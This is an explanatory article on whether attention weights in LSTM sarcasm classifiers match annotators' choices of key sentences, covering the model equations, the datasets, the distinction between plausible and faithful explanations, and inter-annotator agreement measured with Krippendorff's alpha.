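# Do attention weights in recurrent text classifiers match human choices of the key sentence?

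## The question and the terms it uses

Sarcasm detection is the use of computers to classify text as sarcastic or not. Many programs classify a post on its own, although the sarcasm in a conversation often depends on the post before it. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan, 2018) gives an example from Twitter. One user explains that aeroplane window shades stay open during take-off and landing so that people can see a fire if there is an accident. Another replies "awesome one more reason to feel really great about flying" with the hashtag #sarcasm.

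Without the hashtag, the reply could pass for praise. A reader asked which part of this exchange shows the sarcasm could reasonably point to the words "really great", which look exaggerated, or to the mention of fire and accidents in the earlier tweet, which makes those words absurd. When a program labels the reply as sarcastic, researchers often try to identify the part that led to the label by looking at the program's attention weights, which are numbers it computes for the parts of a text while reaching a decision.

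The current turn is the reply that the program has to label, and the prior turn is the post that the reply answers. A trigger sentence is a sentence in the prior turn that people say provoked the sarcasm. The sarcastic sentence is the one sentence in the current turn that people say expresses the sarcasm.

### Classifiers, LSTMs and attention weights

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort questions by topic or predict the star rating of a review. A classifier learns from labeled texts by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. People don't usually mark which words or sentences in those texts matter.

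The classifiers in the sarcasm studies read text with a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. This is a recurrent network: it processes a sequence one step at a time, combining each new item, represented as a vector (a list of numbers), with a memory of the earlier ones. Three gates control the memory. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory is kept at each step, the input gate sets how much new material is added, and the output gate sets how much of the memory goes into the vector that the network passes on. When each step is a sentence, a post of four sentences yields four vectors. Each vector represents one sentence, but the fourth also contains some information from the first three because the network keeps its memory from one step to the next.

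The classifier needs a single vector to decide on a label, and attention is one way to make it. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, describe what the many variants of attention have in common. The network computes a non-negative weight for each part of the text so that the weights sum to 1, multiplies each part's vector by its weight, and adds up the results. If a post has three sentences with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 0.7 times the first sentence's vector, plus 0.2 times the second's, plus 0.1 times the third's. During training, the network learns to set these weights, along with everything else, in a way that helps it get the labels right. (The equations are given with the account of how Ghosh and colleagues built their classifier.)

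Weights like these are easy to read as reasons, since they seem to show that the first sentence accounts for 70% of the decision. They are also convenient, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) observe in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, because attention supplies one weight per input and is easy to extract. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), who designed the sentence-level attention that the sarcasm studies adapted, encouraged this reading themselves. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, they listed two benefits of their design: better performance and insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. One of their examples is a five-sentence restaurant review whose writer calls the pork belly delicious and admits to not even liking scallops before praising the ones served. The remark about not liking scallops sounds negative on its own,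 but Yang and colleagues reported that their model disregarded it and gave weight to the sentences with strong praise, much as a person would.

A sentence's share in the summary can differ from its share in the decision, because the last layer of the classifier may respond strongly to one sentence's vector and hardly at all to another's. Suppose the three vectors in the post above would push the output towards "sarcastic" by 0.1, 2 and 0 units if each had full weight. After weighting, the pushes are 0.07, 0.4 and 0, so the second sentence supplies about 85% of the total push even though its weight is only 0.2.

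The weights are also relative to the text they cover. The sarcasm models compute one set for the prior turn and another for the current turn. Each set sums to 1, so the weights cannot be used to tell whether the prior turn mattered more than the current one. If a text has only one sentence, that sentence gets a weight of 1 whatever its content. Ghosh and colleagues treated each tweet as one sentence, so if the window-shade tweet is the only context, both sentence weights for that exchange are 1. Comparing the weights with human choices therefore requires longer texts, which the studies took from discussion forums, where posts average three to four sentences.

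### Sarcasm, and what a label on a post leaves open

The studies define sarcasm broadly. Their instructions to annotators describe it as speech or writing "which means the opposite of what it seems to say", usually to mock or insult someone or to be funny. Ghosh and colleagues took the idea of opposite meaning from a tradition in the philosophy of language that goes back to Paul Grice, and the idea of mockery from the researchers who had built one of their forum collections. They drew no clear line between sarcasm and verbal irony. "I love waiting at the doctor's office for hours" fits the first half of the definition well, but other posts in the data fit only the second half, about the writer's aim. In one debate, a user who tells a creationist that he is reading far too much into his "precious Bible" is mocking him but seems to mean what he says.

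The sarcasm labels come from either the writers or paid annotators. Writers mark their own intended sarcasm, on Twitter with hashtags such as #sarcasm and on Reddit by ending a post with "/s". In the Internet Argument Corpus, a collection of forum debates on social and political topics, paid annotators judged whether posts seemed sarcastic to them, whether or not the writer intended sarcasm.

Each label applies to a whole post. Annotators of the Internet Argument Corpus had to label a post sarcastic if any part of it was, so a post with one sarcastic sentence among five has the same label as a post that is sarcastic throughout. A classifier trained on such data receives the text and the label, but not the location of the sarcasm. It can reach the right label by using the sarcastic sentence, a word that happens to be common in sarcastic posts, or several weak signals at once. Length makes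 the task harder. About 75% of the sarcastic posts from this corpus that the sentence-attention model missed had five or more sentences, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the other sentences obscured the cue.

Sentence weights are attractive because of this gap between label and location. Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan (2017), in *The Role of Conversation Context for Sarcasm Detection in Online Interactions*, chose attention over sentences partly because it could identify the exact sentence in the prior turn that triggers the sarcasm. Checking whether it does requires an independent judgment of the location, so they asked people to pick the sentence. The 2018 paper allows that a post can contain several sarcastic sentences, or be sarcastic in general with no single sentence responsible. In such a post, a mismatch between the weights and people's choices doesn't necessarily mean that either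 is wrong.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

If the sentence with the highest weight is the one that people choose, the match could matter for two reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for them, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is how accurately the interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. According to *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), a study of attention in LSTM classifiers, faithful attention weights would be large on the words relevant to the classifier's decision.

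In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg add that an interpretation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct. Faithfulness does not depend on correctness either. Serrano and Smith count a model as interpretable even when its output is wrong, as long as the explanation identifies what caused the error. They want an explanation both to make sense to people and to give the true reasons.

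An invented forum post shows how the two properties can combine. It has three sentences: (1) "The council met on Tuesday." (2) "What a treat, paying double to park outside my own house." (3) "The new rates start in May." A classifier labels the post as sarcastic, and every reader picks sentence 2 as the sarcastic one.

| Sentence with the highest weight | What the label turned on | Plausible? | Faithful? |
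|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The mock praise in sentence 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The word "council" in sentence 1, which happened to be common in sarcastic training posts | Yes | No |
| 1 | The word "council" in sentence 1 | No | Yes |
| 3 | The mock praise in sentence 2 | No | No |

An LSTM can easily produce weights that look right but mislead. The network reads sentence 1 before sentence 2, and its memory can carry a trace of "council" into the vector for sentence 2. If that trace decides the output, a high weight on the vector correctly marks the vector as important but wrongly suggests that sentence 2 itself was. Bastings and Filippova make the more general point that attention weights apply at one stage of the computation, to vectors that may already contain information from other inputs.

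A comparison with human choices cannot separate these cases because it records only where the highest weight lies. A high weight on sentence 2 counts as agreement whether the classifier based its label on the mock praise or on "council". A high weight on sentence 1 counts as disagreement even if "council" was the reason for the label, though that disagreement would be useful because it would alert the developer to a fault in the training data. To tell the cases apart, one has to intervene on the classifier, for instance with a simple erasure test that deletes one sentence at a time and checks whether the label changes.

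Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

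Treating agreement as evidence of what a classifier used assumes that the classifier gets its labels right for the reasons people would give. On that assumption, a classifier that is usually right about sarcasm has presumably learned to use the sarcastic sentences, and a high weight on such a sentence probably reflects what it used. But whether the assumption holds is a large part of what the weights were supposed to reveal. Ghosh and colleagues saw some of this difficulty in their first paper, where they repeated a warning from earlier work on attention that such interpretations need care because a classifier need not rely solely on its attention weights.

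Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so some input will always expose a difference between them. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. For the sarcasm classifiers, that means asking how often removing the top-weighted sentence would change the label, and on which posts.

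### The short answer

In the sarcasm studies, attention weights predicted people's choices moderately well at best. The sentence with the highest weight was also the majority choice in 13 to 51% of posts, depending on the collection and on whether people were looking for a trigger sentence or the sarcastic sentence. The posts had three to seven sentences, so if people settle on one sentence, a random pick would match it in a third of the shortest posts and a seventh of the longest. The 13% result is therefore no better than guessing.

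Higher agreement between the weights and human choices would not have shown that the weights explain the classifier's decision, because the studies did not test how removing sentences or altering weights affected the output. Researchers who later ran such tests on other classifiers disagreed about how much attention explains. Jain and Wallace (2019) were sceptical in *Attention is not Explanation*.

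The sarcasm results date from 2017 and 2018. Transformers, the networks behind current large language models, have since replaced LSTMs in most language tasks, and the percentages do not apply to them. The usual LSTM classifier has a single attention mechanism, which gives each input one weight. A Transformer has many attention mechanisms spread over its layers, so it has no single list of weights to compare with a human choice.

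Researchers still distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations when they study newer models. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and names attention among the earlier methods that often gave plausible but unfaithful explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded view of faithfulness and adds that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about measuring faithfulness, describes this measurement as an open validation problem because conclusions about faithfulness can vary from one task or model to another.

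## Building a classifier that weights sentences

Yang and colleagues designed their network for single documents. Ghosh and colleagues added a second LSTM so the classifier could read a post together with the post it answers. They compared several versions of this design on three collections of paired posts.

### The posts and their labels

| Collection | Pairs of posts | Training pairs | Test pairs | Average sentences, prior turn | Average sentences, current turn | Source of the labels |
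|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Argument Corpus | 4,692 | 3,756 | 468 | 3.2 | 3.5 | Paid annotators |
| Reddit | 50,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 4.1 | 3.9 | Writers, with "/s" |
| Twitter | 25,991 | 20,792 | 2,600 | 1.7 | 1.5 | Writers, with hashtags |

The remaining tenth of each collection was used to choose settings. Sarcastic posts make up half of each forum collection and 47% of the Twitter collection.

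In the Internet Argument Corpus, a post counts as sarcastic only if most of its annotators labeled it sarcastic. The part of the corpus with sarcasm labels originally held 9,400 posts, but only half are available for research. For Reddit, Ghosh and colleagues started from a public collection of over a million posts and kept 50,000, choosing current turns of three to seven sentences. The "/s" marker misses some sarcastic posts because some writers don't know it or use it only when the sarcasm isn't obvious. The Reddit collection's compilers had three people check 500 posts without the marker, and they judged about 3% to be sarcastic.

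Twitter has no marker for sincerity, so the non-sarcastic tweets are ones that end in hashtags such as #happy or #angry. These tweets are harder to tell from sarcastic tweets than neutral ones would be, because sarcastic tweets often contain emotional words too. A tweet's context can include up to five earlier tweets from the same conversation.

A classifier trained on one collection does not transfer well to another. Ghosh and colleagues trained their sentence-attention model on Reddit and tested it on the Internet Argument Corpus, where it scored 62.3 on sarcastic posts by F1, a measure explained below that combines two kinds of accuracy into a score out of 100. The same model scored 73.7 when trained on the Internet Argument Corpus, which has less than a tenth as many training posts. They attribute the lower score to the different sources of the labels and probably also to different topics.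 A sentence that helps to predict a writer's "/s" may therefore do little to predict what annotators will call sarcastic, and models trained on the two collections may give high attention weights to different kinds of sentences.

### From word vectors to a label

The classifier starts by turning words into vectors. For the forum posts, Ghosh and colleagues used ready-made vectors of 300 numbers each from word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar surroundings. For Twitter they used vectors of 100 numbers, built from over 2.5 million tweets. To represent a sentence, they averaged the vectors of its words. If sentence $j$ has $T_j$ words with vectors $w_{j1}, w_{j2}, \ldots$, its vector is

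$$x_j = \frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{k=1}^{T_j} w_{jk}$$

Averaging word vectors discards word order, so "This is not bad, it is great" and "This is not great, it is bad" get the same vector. Averaging also weakens a cue that depends on one word, since each word in a twenty-word sentence contributes only a twentieth of the average.

An LSTM then reads the sentence vectors in order. At sentence $j$ it combines $x_j$ with its previous output $h_{j-1}$ to compute the three gates and a candidate for new memory, $\tilde{c}_j$:

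$$i_j = \sigma(W_i[h_{j-1}, x_j] + b_i)$$

$$f_j = \sigma(W_f[h_{j-1}, x_j] + b_f)$$

$$o_j = \sigma(W_o[h_{j-1}, x_j] + b_o)$$

$$\tilde{c}_j = \tanh(W_c[h_{j-1}, x_j] + b_c)$$

Here $i_j$, $f_j$ and $o_j$ are the input, forget and output gates. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. Training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The network then updates its memory $c_j$ and produces the sentence state $h_j$:

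$$c_j = f_j \odot c_{j-1} + i_j \odot \tilde{c}_j$$

$$h_j = o_j \odot \tanh(c_j)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication element by element, so the network can keep one element of its memory while it overwrites another.

The attention step gives each sentence state a score. It first passes the state through a small layer, then multiplies the result by a vector $u_s$:

$$u_j = \tanh(W_s h_j + b_s), \qquad e_j = u_j^\top u_s$$

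The score $e_j$ is high when $u_j$ points in a similar direction to $u_s$. Yang and colleagues liken their version of $u_s$ to a fixed query, which at the word level is "what is the informative word". The vector $u_s$ starts out random, and training adjusts it along with the model's other parameters. After training, the model uses the same $u_s$ for every post.

A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the weights give the summary $v$:

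$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad v = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$$

Suppose a post has three sentences with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Each extra point multiplies a sentence's weight relative to the others by about 2.72, and no sentence gets a weight of exactly 0.

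The classifier does all this twice. One LSTM and its attention step produce a summary of the prior turn, $v_{pt}$, and a second pair produces a summary of the current turn, $v_{ct}$. The final layer joins the summaries end to end and computes two probabilities, one for "sarcastic" and one for "not sarcastic":

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W[v_{pt}, v_{ct}] + b)$$

Ghosh and colleagues trained the network for 30 passes through the data. They used only the first ten sentences of each post and limited each sentence to fifty words. About 100 prior turns in the Internet Argument Corpus exceeded the ten-sentence limit.

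### What each part of the design adds

Of the 468 test posts from the Internet Argument Corpus, 234 are sarcastic. Recall is the share of those 234 that a classifier finds, and precision is the share of the posts it classifies as sarcastic that are labeled sarcastic. The F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The table gives the F1 scores that Ghosh and colleagues reported and counts of posts calculated from their recall figures.

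| Classifier | Sarcastic posts found (of 234) | F1, sarcastic | F1, not sarcastic | All posts labeled correctly (of 468) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LSTM, current turn only | 155 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 316 |
| One LSTM, both turns run together | 159 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 308 |
| Two LSTMs, no attention | 186 | 72.2 | 66.0 | 325 |
| Conditional LSTM, no attention | 180 | 73.3 | 70.6 | 337 |
| Sentence attention, current turn only | 166 | 70.2 | 69.5 | 327 |
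| Sentence attention, both turns | 192 | 73.7 | 67.0 | 331 |
| Word and sentence attention, both turns | 174 | 69.9 | 65.8 | 318 |

Adding the prior turn helped only when it had its own LSTM. A single LSTM that read both turns as one text did slightly worse than one that read the current turn alone, while separate LSTMs raised the sarcastic F1 from 67.1 to 72.2. To explain the difference, Ghosh and colleagues argue that combining the two texts too early blurs the incongruity, or clash, between what the reply seems to mean and the situation it answers.

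The F1 scores for sarcastic posts overstate the gain. A program that called every post sarcastic would score 66.7 on that measure, since its recall would be 100% and its precision 50%. The version with two LSTMs found 31 more sarcastic posts than the version that read only the current turn, but it wrongly called 22 more posts sarcastic, so it labeled only nine more posts correctly.

The conditional LSTM comes from research on textual entailment, where a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) had one LSTM read the premise, then used its final memory as the starting memory of a second LSTM, which read the hypothesis. This model reached 80.9% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for an earlier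 network that encoded the two sentences independently. They also changed the word vectors, so the new reading method may not account for the whole gain. Rocktäschel's thesis, *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017), explains that the method helps because the second LSTM only has to track whether the incoming words agree with the premise, contradict it or are unrelated to it.

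In the conditional model for sarcasm, a first LSTM reads the prior turn and a second reads the current turn. This model labeled the most posts in the Internet Argument Corpus correctly, six more than the model with sentence attention on both turns. The attention model had the higher sarcastic F1 because it found 12 more sarcastic posts, though it also mislabeled 18 more posts as sarcastic. With 468 test posts, sampling error on a single model's count is around 19 posts either way, so neither difference is strong evidence that one model is better. The conditional model has no attention step and gives no sentence weights, so the comparison with human choices had to use the attention model, which mislabels about three posts in ten.

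Word-level attention made the classifier worse. In Yang and colleagues' full design, the hierarchical attention network, a recurrent network reads the words of each sentence, and word attention combines them into a sentence vector. A second recurrent network reads the sentence vectors, and sentence attention combines them into a document vector. Both networks read in both directions and use gated recurrent units, which are similar to LSTMs but have no separate memory cell.

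Ghosh and colleagues tried this two-level attention on each turn and got an F1 of 69.9 on the sarcastic class, compared with 73.7 when they averaged the word vectors. They suspected that the extra parameters made the network overfit the small corpus, learning quirks of the training posts that don't hold for new ones. The corpus had 3,756 training pairs, while the smallest collection that Yang and colleagues used has 335,018 reviews, almost 90 times as many. On Reddit, with 40,000 training pairs, the gap between the two versions narrowed to about two points (74.6 and 76.7).

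Attention improved classification only slightly on most collections, though more on Twitter. Yang and colleagues also tested a version of their network that gives every word and every sentence equal weight, and its accuracy on six collections was only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points lower than with learned weights. Sentence attention raised the sarcastic F1 of the two-LSTM model by 1.5 points on the Internet Argument Corpus and 2.6 on Reddit, compared with 7.0 on Twitter. A classifier can therefore do nearly as well on forum posts, which supplied the comparison with human choices, without weighting some sentences more than others. Training on those posts thus only weakly pushes the weights toward the sentence that a person would choose.

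### The reply has no effect on the prior turn's weights

The classifier computes the weights for the prior turn from only that turn's sentences, the parameters of the LSTM that reads it and the vector $u_s$, without using the reply. If two people answer the same post, one mocking its first sentence and the other its third, the classifier gives the post's sentences the same weights both times. People who pick the trigger sentence see the reply, so they would probably pick the first sentence in one case and the third in the other, and the sentence with the highest weight can match at most one of those choices.

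In one forum exchange, a user's post ends "And I've held my tongue on this as long as I can". The reply begins "Well, it's not as though you hold your tongue all that often". That sentence in the post got the highest weight, and most annotators chose it too. Ghosh and colleagues took this as a sign that the model attends to sentences that cohere semantically with the reply. But the sentence would have had the same weight if the reply had mocked the post's opening words instead. The network may have learned that such declarations often draw sarcasm, or it may favour the last sentence of a post. Either would make its choice match the annotators' without any comparison between the post and the reply.

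The weights on the current turn also do not depend on the prior turn. Someone who reads "feel really great about flying" after a warning about fires can see why the praise is sarcastic, but the model computes the attention weights for the reply without using the warning.

The two turns meet only in the final layer, and even there the published design keeps their effects separate. With a single softmax layer, the log-odds of the label are a sum:

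$$\log\frac{p(\text{sarcastic})}{p(\text{not sarcastic})} = a^\top v_{pt} + b^\top v_{ct} + d$$

The vectors $a$ and $b$ and the number $d$ are the same for all posts, so a given prior turn raises or lowers the log-odds by the same amount whatever the reply. The network can learn that some posts attract sarcasm and that some replies sound sarcastic, but it cannot learn that a particular reply clashes with a particular post. Incongruity is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gain from using two LSTMs.

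An additional hidden layer before the softmax would let the two summaries interact, but the papers do not describe one. Readers can check for one, and check that the experiments followed the printed equations, in the code Fabbri released for the 2017 paper (*deep_learning_nlp_sarcasm*). A hidden layer would not change the point about attention, because the network computes the attention weights before the summaries reach that layer.

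The conditional LSTM does not have this restriction, because its second network starts from a memory of the prior turn and can process the reply in that context. It outperformed two separate LSTMs on Twitter, with an F1 of 76.3 against 69.4 for the sarcastic class, but did worse on Reddit, with 72.6 against 74.1.

### Taking the query from the reply

Rocktäschel and colleagues had already published an attention step that depends on the second text. In their entailment model, the query comes from the state of the network after it has read the hypothesis. Applied to sarcasm, with $r$ as the final state of the LSTM that reads the reply, the weights on the prior turn would be

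$$m_j = \tanh(W_y h_j + W_h r), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w^\top m_j)}{\sum_k \exp(w^\top m_k)}$$

The vector $w$ is still fixed after training, but $r$ now changes with the reply. With one reply, the three sentences of a post could score 2, 1 and 0, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With another reply, they could score 0, 1 and 2, which reverses the order of the weights and moves the top weight from the first sentence to the third.

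The reply can affect the weights only because of the tanh function. Without it, the reply would add the same amount, $w^\top W_h r$, to every sentence's score. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the weights would not change. With tanh, the effect of adding $W_h r$ depends on the sentence state it is added to, so the reply can change the order of the scores.

In the entailment task, this kind of attention raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%, and computing new weights for each word of the hypothesis raised it to 83.5%. In one published example, the premise mentions a yellow toy and a pink coat, and the hypothesis gets the coat's colour wrong. The weights favoured "pink" over "yellow", as they should if they depend on the hypothesis. Rocktäschel and colleagues picked their examples by hand from a small random sample, so this one doesn't show how often the weights behave this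 way.

Their design makes it harder to read the weights as reasons for the label. The final layer receives both the weighted summary of the premise and the last state of the network that read both sentences. The label can therefore depend on information about the premise that never passed through the attention step, which is why Rocktäschel and colleagues advised care in interpreting the weights. In the sentence-attention model for sarcasm, by contrast, the final layer receives information about a turn only through that turn's weighted sum.

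In later work on sarcasm, *Bi-ISCA* (Mishra, Kaushik and Dey, 2020) did connect the sentences of a conversation. Its detector for short social media comments is built around attention between sentences in both directions.

### Each sentence state also carries earlier sentences

A weight on sentence 3 applies to the state $h_3$, which the LSTM computes from its memory after three sentences. If the memory starts empty, writing out the update rule step by step gives

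$$c_3 = i_3 \odot \tilde{c}_3 + f_3 \odot i_2 \odot \tilde{c}_2 + f_3 \odot f_2 \odot i_1 \odot \tilde{c}_1$$

The last term comes from sentence 1. If both forget gates are 0.9, that term keeps 81% of its original strength. Sentence 1 also has an indirect effect, because the gates and candidate memory for each later sentence depend on the previous state. A weight of 0.67 on $h_3$ therefore applies to a mixture of all three sentences, and the attention step cannot divide it among them.

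Ghosh and colleagues describe an LSTM that reads in one direction, so the first state reflects only the first sentence and the last state can reflect the whole post. A network that put nearly all its weight on the last state would work much like an ordinary LSTM classifier, which usually uses only that state, and its weights would not show where in the post the cue was.

In Yang and colleagues' bidirectional network, every state can also contain material from later sentences. They describe a sentence's state as a summary of the neighbouring sentences that still focuses on the sentence itself. *Multilevel Text Alignment with Cross-Document Attention* (2020) uses the term "contextualized sentence vector" for the vectors that the sentence-level weights act on in these networks. The strength of a state's focus on its own sentence depends on the gates, which vary from one post to the next.

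The mixing begins only at the sentence level. The averaged vector $x_3$ contains only the words of sentence 3, and the lower level of Yang and colleagues' network also encodes each sentence separately. Remy, Tixier and Vazirgiannis (2019), in *Bidirectional Context-Aware Hierarchical Attention Network for Document Understanding*, regard this isolation as a major limitation and let the sentence encoder use the surrounding sentences as context. Their bidirectional version outperformed the original on three large collections of texts. However, it is harder to attribute its weights to single sentences, because even the lower-level vectors now depend on other sentences.

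The opposite change would be to leave out the LSTM and apply attention directly to the averaged vectors $x_j$. A weight on sentence 3 would then apply only to the words of sentence 3, which is closer to what annotators judge when they pick a sentence. But the classifier would lose sentence order and any cue that depends on reading one sentence after another.

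## Asking people which sentence carries the cue

The sarcasm labels apply to whole posts, so Ghosh and colleagues had to collect judgments about single sentences. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first experiment, workers marked which sentences in a prior turn triggered a sarcastic reply. In the second, workers picked the sarcastic sentence in the reply and then marked its triggers.

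### The two experiments

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of posts | 85 from the Internet Argument Corpus | 60 from the Internet Argument Corpus, 100 from Reddit |
| Length limit | Three to seven sentences in the prior turn | Three to seven sentences in each turn |
| Sarcastic sentence | Not asked | Exactly one |
| Trigger sentences | One or more, up to the whole prior turn | One or more |
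| Workers per pair | 5 | 5 |
| Total responses | 425 | 800 |
| Pay per response | 7 cents | 7 cents |

The 85 pairs include every sarcastic test post from the Internet Argument Corpus whose prior turn had three to seven sentences. They make up a little over a third of the 234 sarcastic posts in the test set. Ghosh and colleagues left out longer prior turns because they expected the task to become too complicated, but this removed the posts where a reader would most want help finding the key sentence. The 60 pairs from the same corpus in the second experiment are a subset of the 85.

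Workers could take part only if they had completed over 8,000 tasks on the site, with more than 95% of their work accepted. The pay was the same in both experiments, although the second had two questions. A worker who spent a minute on each pair would have earned $4.20 an hour. The 1,225 responses cost about $86 before the site's fees, so repeating the experiments would be cheap even at several times the pay.

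Each worker read a definition of sarcasm and some worked examples, then saw a pair of posts with numbered sentences and entered the numbers of the ones they chose. The second post was labeled "sarcastic reply" or "sarcastic post", so workers did not have to decide whether it was sarcastic. Ghosh and colleagues told them that sarcasm is often "triggered by only one or just a few of the sentences" in the previous post.

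However, every worked example in the two sets of instructions marks two or three triggers. In one, a user complains about having to learn Spanish to order a burger and asks whether English speakers should learn it before going to Miami. The reply asks when he will advocate breeding blond, blue-eyed citizens. The sample answer marks both the user's complaint and his question as triggers. Another example marks all three sentences of the prior turn. Sentence 3 is a trigger in every example, so a worker looking for a pattern could have found one in the position of the triggers as well as in their number.

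Some model answers for the sarcastic sentence are also debatable. In one example, a user describes the Caribbean as free of poverty and full of contented people. Another user replies by asking whether he is kidding, then repeats the word "content" in disbelief and suggests that he "wander off the beach sometime". The model answer is the last sentence, but the second is just as clearly mocking.

### Agreement on triggers

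In the first experiment, all five workers made exactly the same selection in 3% of the 85 posts (two or three posts). They made three or four different selections among them in 58% of posts, and either two or five in the rest.

Exact agreement is hard to reach when people can choose several sentences. A post with three sentences allows seven different selections, and a post with seven allows 127. The number of different selections also doesn't show partial agreement. Suppose five workers mark {2}, {2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {1, 2} and {2}. They made four different selections, but all five chose sentence 2. Marking {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} and {1} would also give four different selections, but no sentence would get more than two votes. Counting the votes for each sentence would distinguish the two cases.

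Ghosh and colleagues also report that three sentences were selected 43% of the time. This could count the sentences that one worker marked, which would mean that many workers marked a large part of a short post. It could also count the sentences that at least one of the five workers marked, in which case the figure mostly reflects how widely their choices were spread.

Ghosh and colleagues think some of the disagreement came from workers' knowledge of world politics. One prior turn concerns a man who chose to fight in Ukraine and died there. Some workers marked both the sentence about his choice and a later one saying that although Russia fuels the conflict, he didn't have to go. In another exchange, workers preferred a sentence about a man's mum as the trigger, apparently because the reply mentions mothers. The classifier cannot use the reply when it computes the prior turn's weights.

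### Krippendorff's alpha, with an example

Agreement is easier to measure when each worker picks exactly one sentence. The simplest measure is the share of pairs of workers who picked the same one, but some of those matches are luck, especially on short posts. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

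where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Ghosh and colleagues treated each sentence number as a separate category, so two choices either match or they don't. With five workers on every post, $D_o$ is the share of pairs of choices on the same post that differ. $D_e$ is the share that differ when the pairs are drawn from the choices on all posts pooled together. The same calculation can be written with counts:

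$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\,\frac{\sum_{c<k} o_{ck}}{\sum_{c<k} n_c\, n_k}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of choices, and $n_c$ is the number of times workers chose sentence number $c$. The term $o_{ck}$ is the number of pairs of workers on the same post who chose $c$ and $k$, divided by one less than the number of workers per post.

Suppose five workers each pick one sentence from four posts, all with three sentences:

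| Post | Sentences chosen | Pairs of workers who differ (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 4 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| D | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 6 |

Ten of the 40 pairs differ, so $D_o$ is 0.25. Workers chose sentence 1 six times and sentences 2 and 3 seven times each. These 20 choices form 190 pairs, of which 6 × 7 + 6 × 7 + 7 × 7 = 133 differ, so $D_e$ is 0.70. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.70, or about 0.64. In the second formula, the $o_{ck}$ add up to 10/4 = 2.5, and 1 − 19 × 2.5/133 gives the same result.

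Ghosh and colleagues measured agreement on which sentence was sarcastic and found an alpha of 0.66 for replies with three sentences, 0.71 for four, 0.65 for five and 0.72 for more than five. This is about the same agreement as in the invented table, where two posts are unanimous, one has a single dissenter and one is split three to two. Many social scientists want an alpha of at least 0.8 before they rely on data, and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. Two of the four scores are in that tentative range and two are just below it. Agreement was no lower for longer replies, but the 160 replies were split into four groups, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

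Ghosh and colleagues call the scores modest and offer two explanations: the task is hard, and a reply may contain several sarcastic sentences. A three-sentence reply from Reddit fits the second explanation. Its writer mentions the usual "nothing to see here" response, exclaims "whew!" and concludes that everyone can sleep at night and ignore the matter. Workers picked different sentences, and each choice is defensible.

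The scores are grouped by length, not by collection, so they don't show whether people agreed less on Reddit than on the Internet Argument Corpus. Separate scores would help check a later explanation by Ghosh and colleagues, who attribute the low match between weights and choices on Reddit to multiple sarcastic sentences.

Using sentence numbers as categories also lowers alpha when workers nearly always pick the last sentence, because the expected disagreement falls. If 19 of the 20 choices in the example had been sentence 3, $D_o$ and $D_e$ would both be 0.1 and alpha would be 0, even though 90% of the pairs would agree. Anyone who reports alpha for this task should therefore also report the raw agreement and how often people chose each position.

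### Measuring agreement on several sentences

Ghosh and colleagues did not compute alpha for the triggers, because they considered standard measures inapplicable when workers can choose several sentences. The version of alpha they used for the sarcastic sentence would indeed work badly, because it would have to treat each combination of sentences as a separate category. The choices {2} and {2, 3} would then count as a complete mismatch, just like {2} and {4}.

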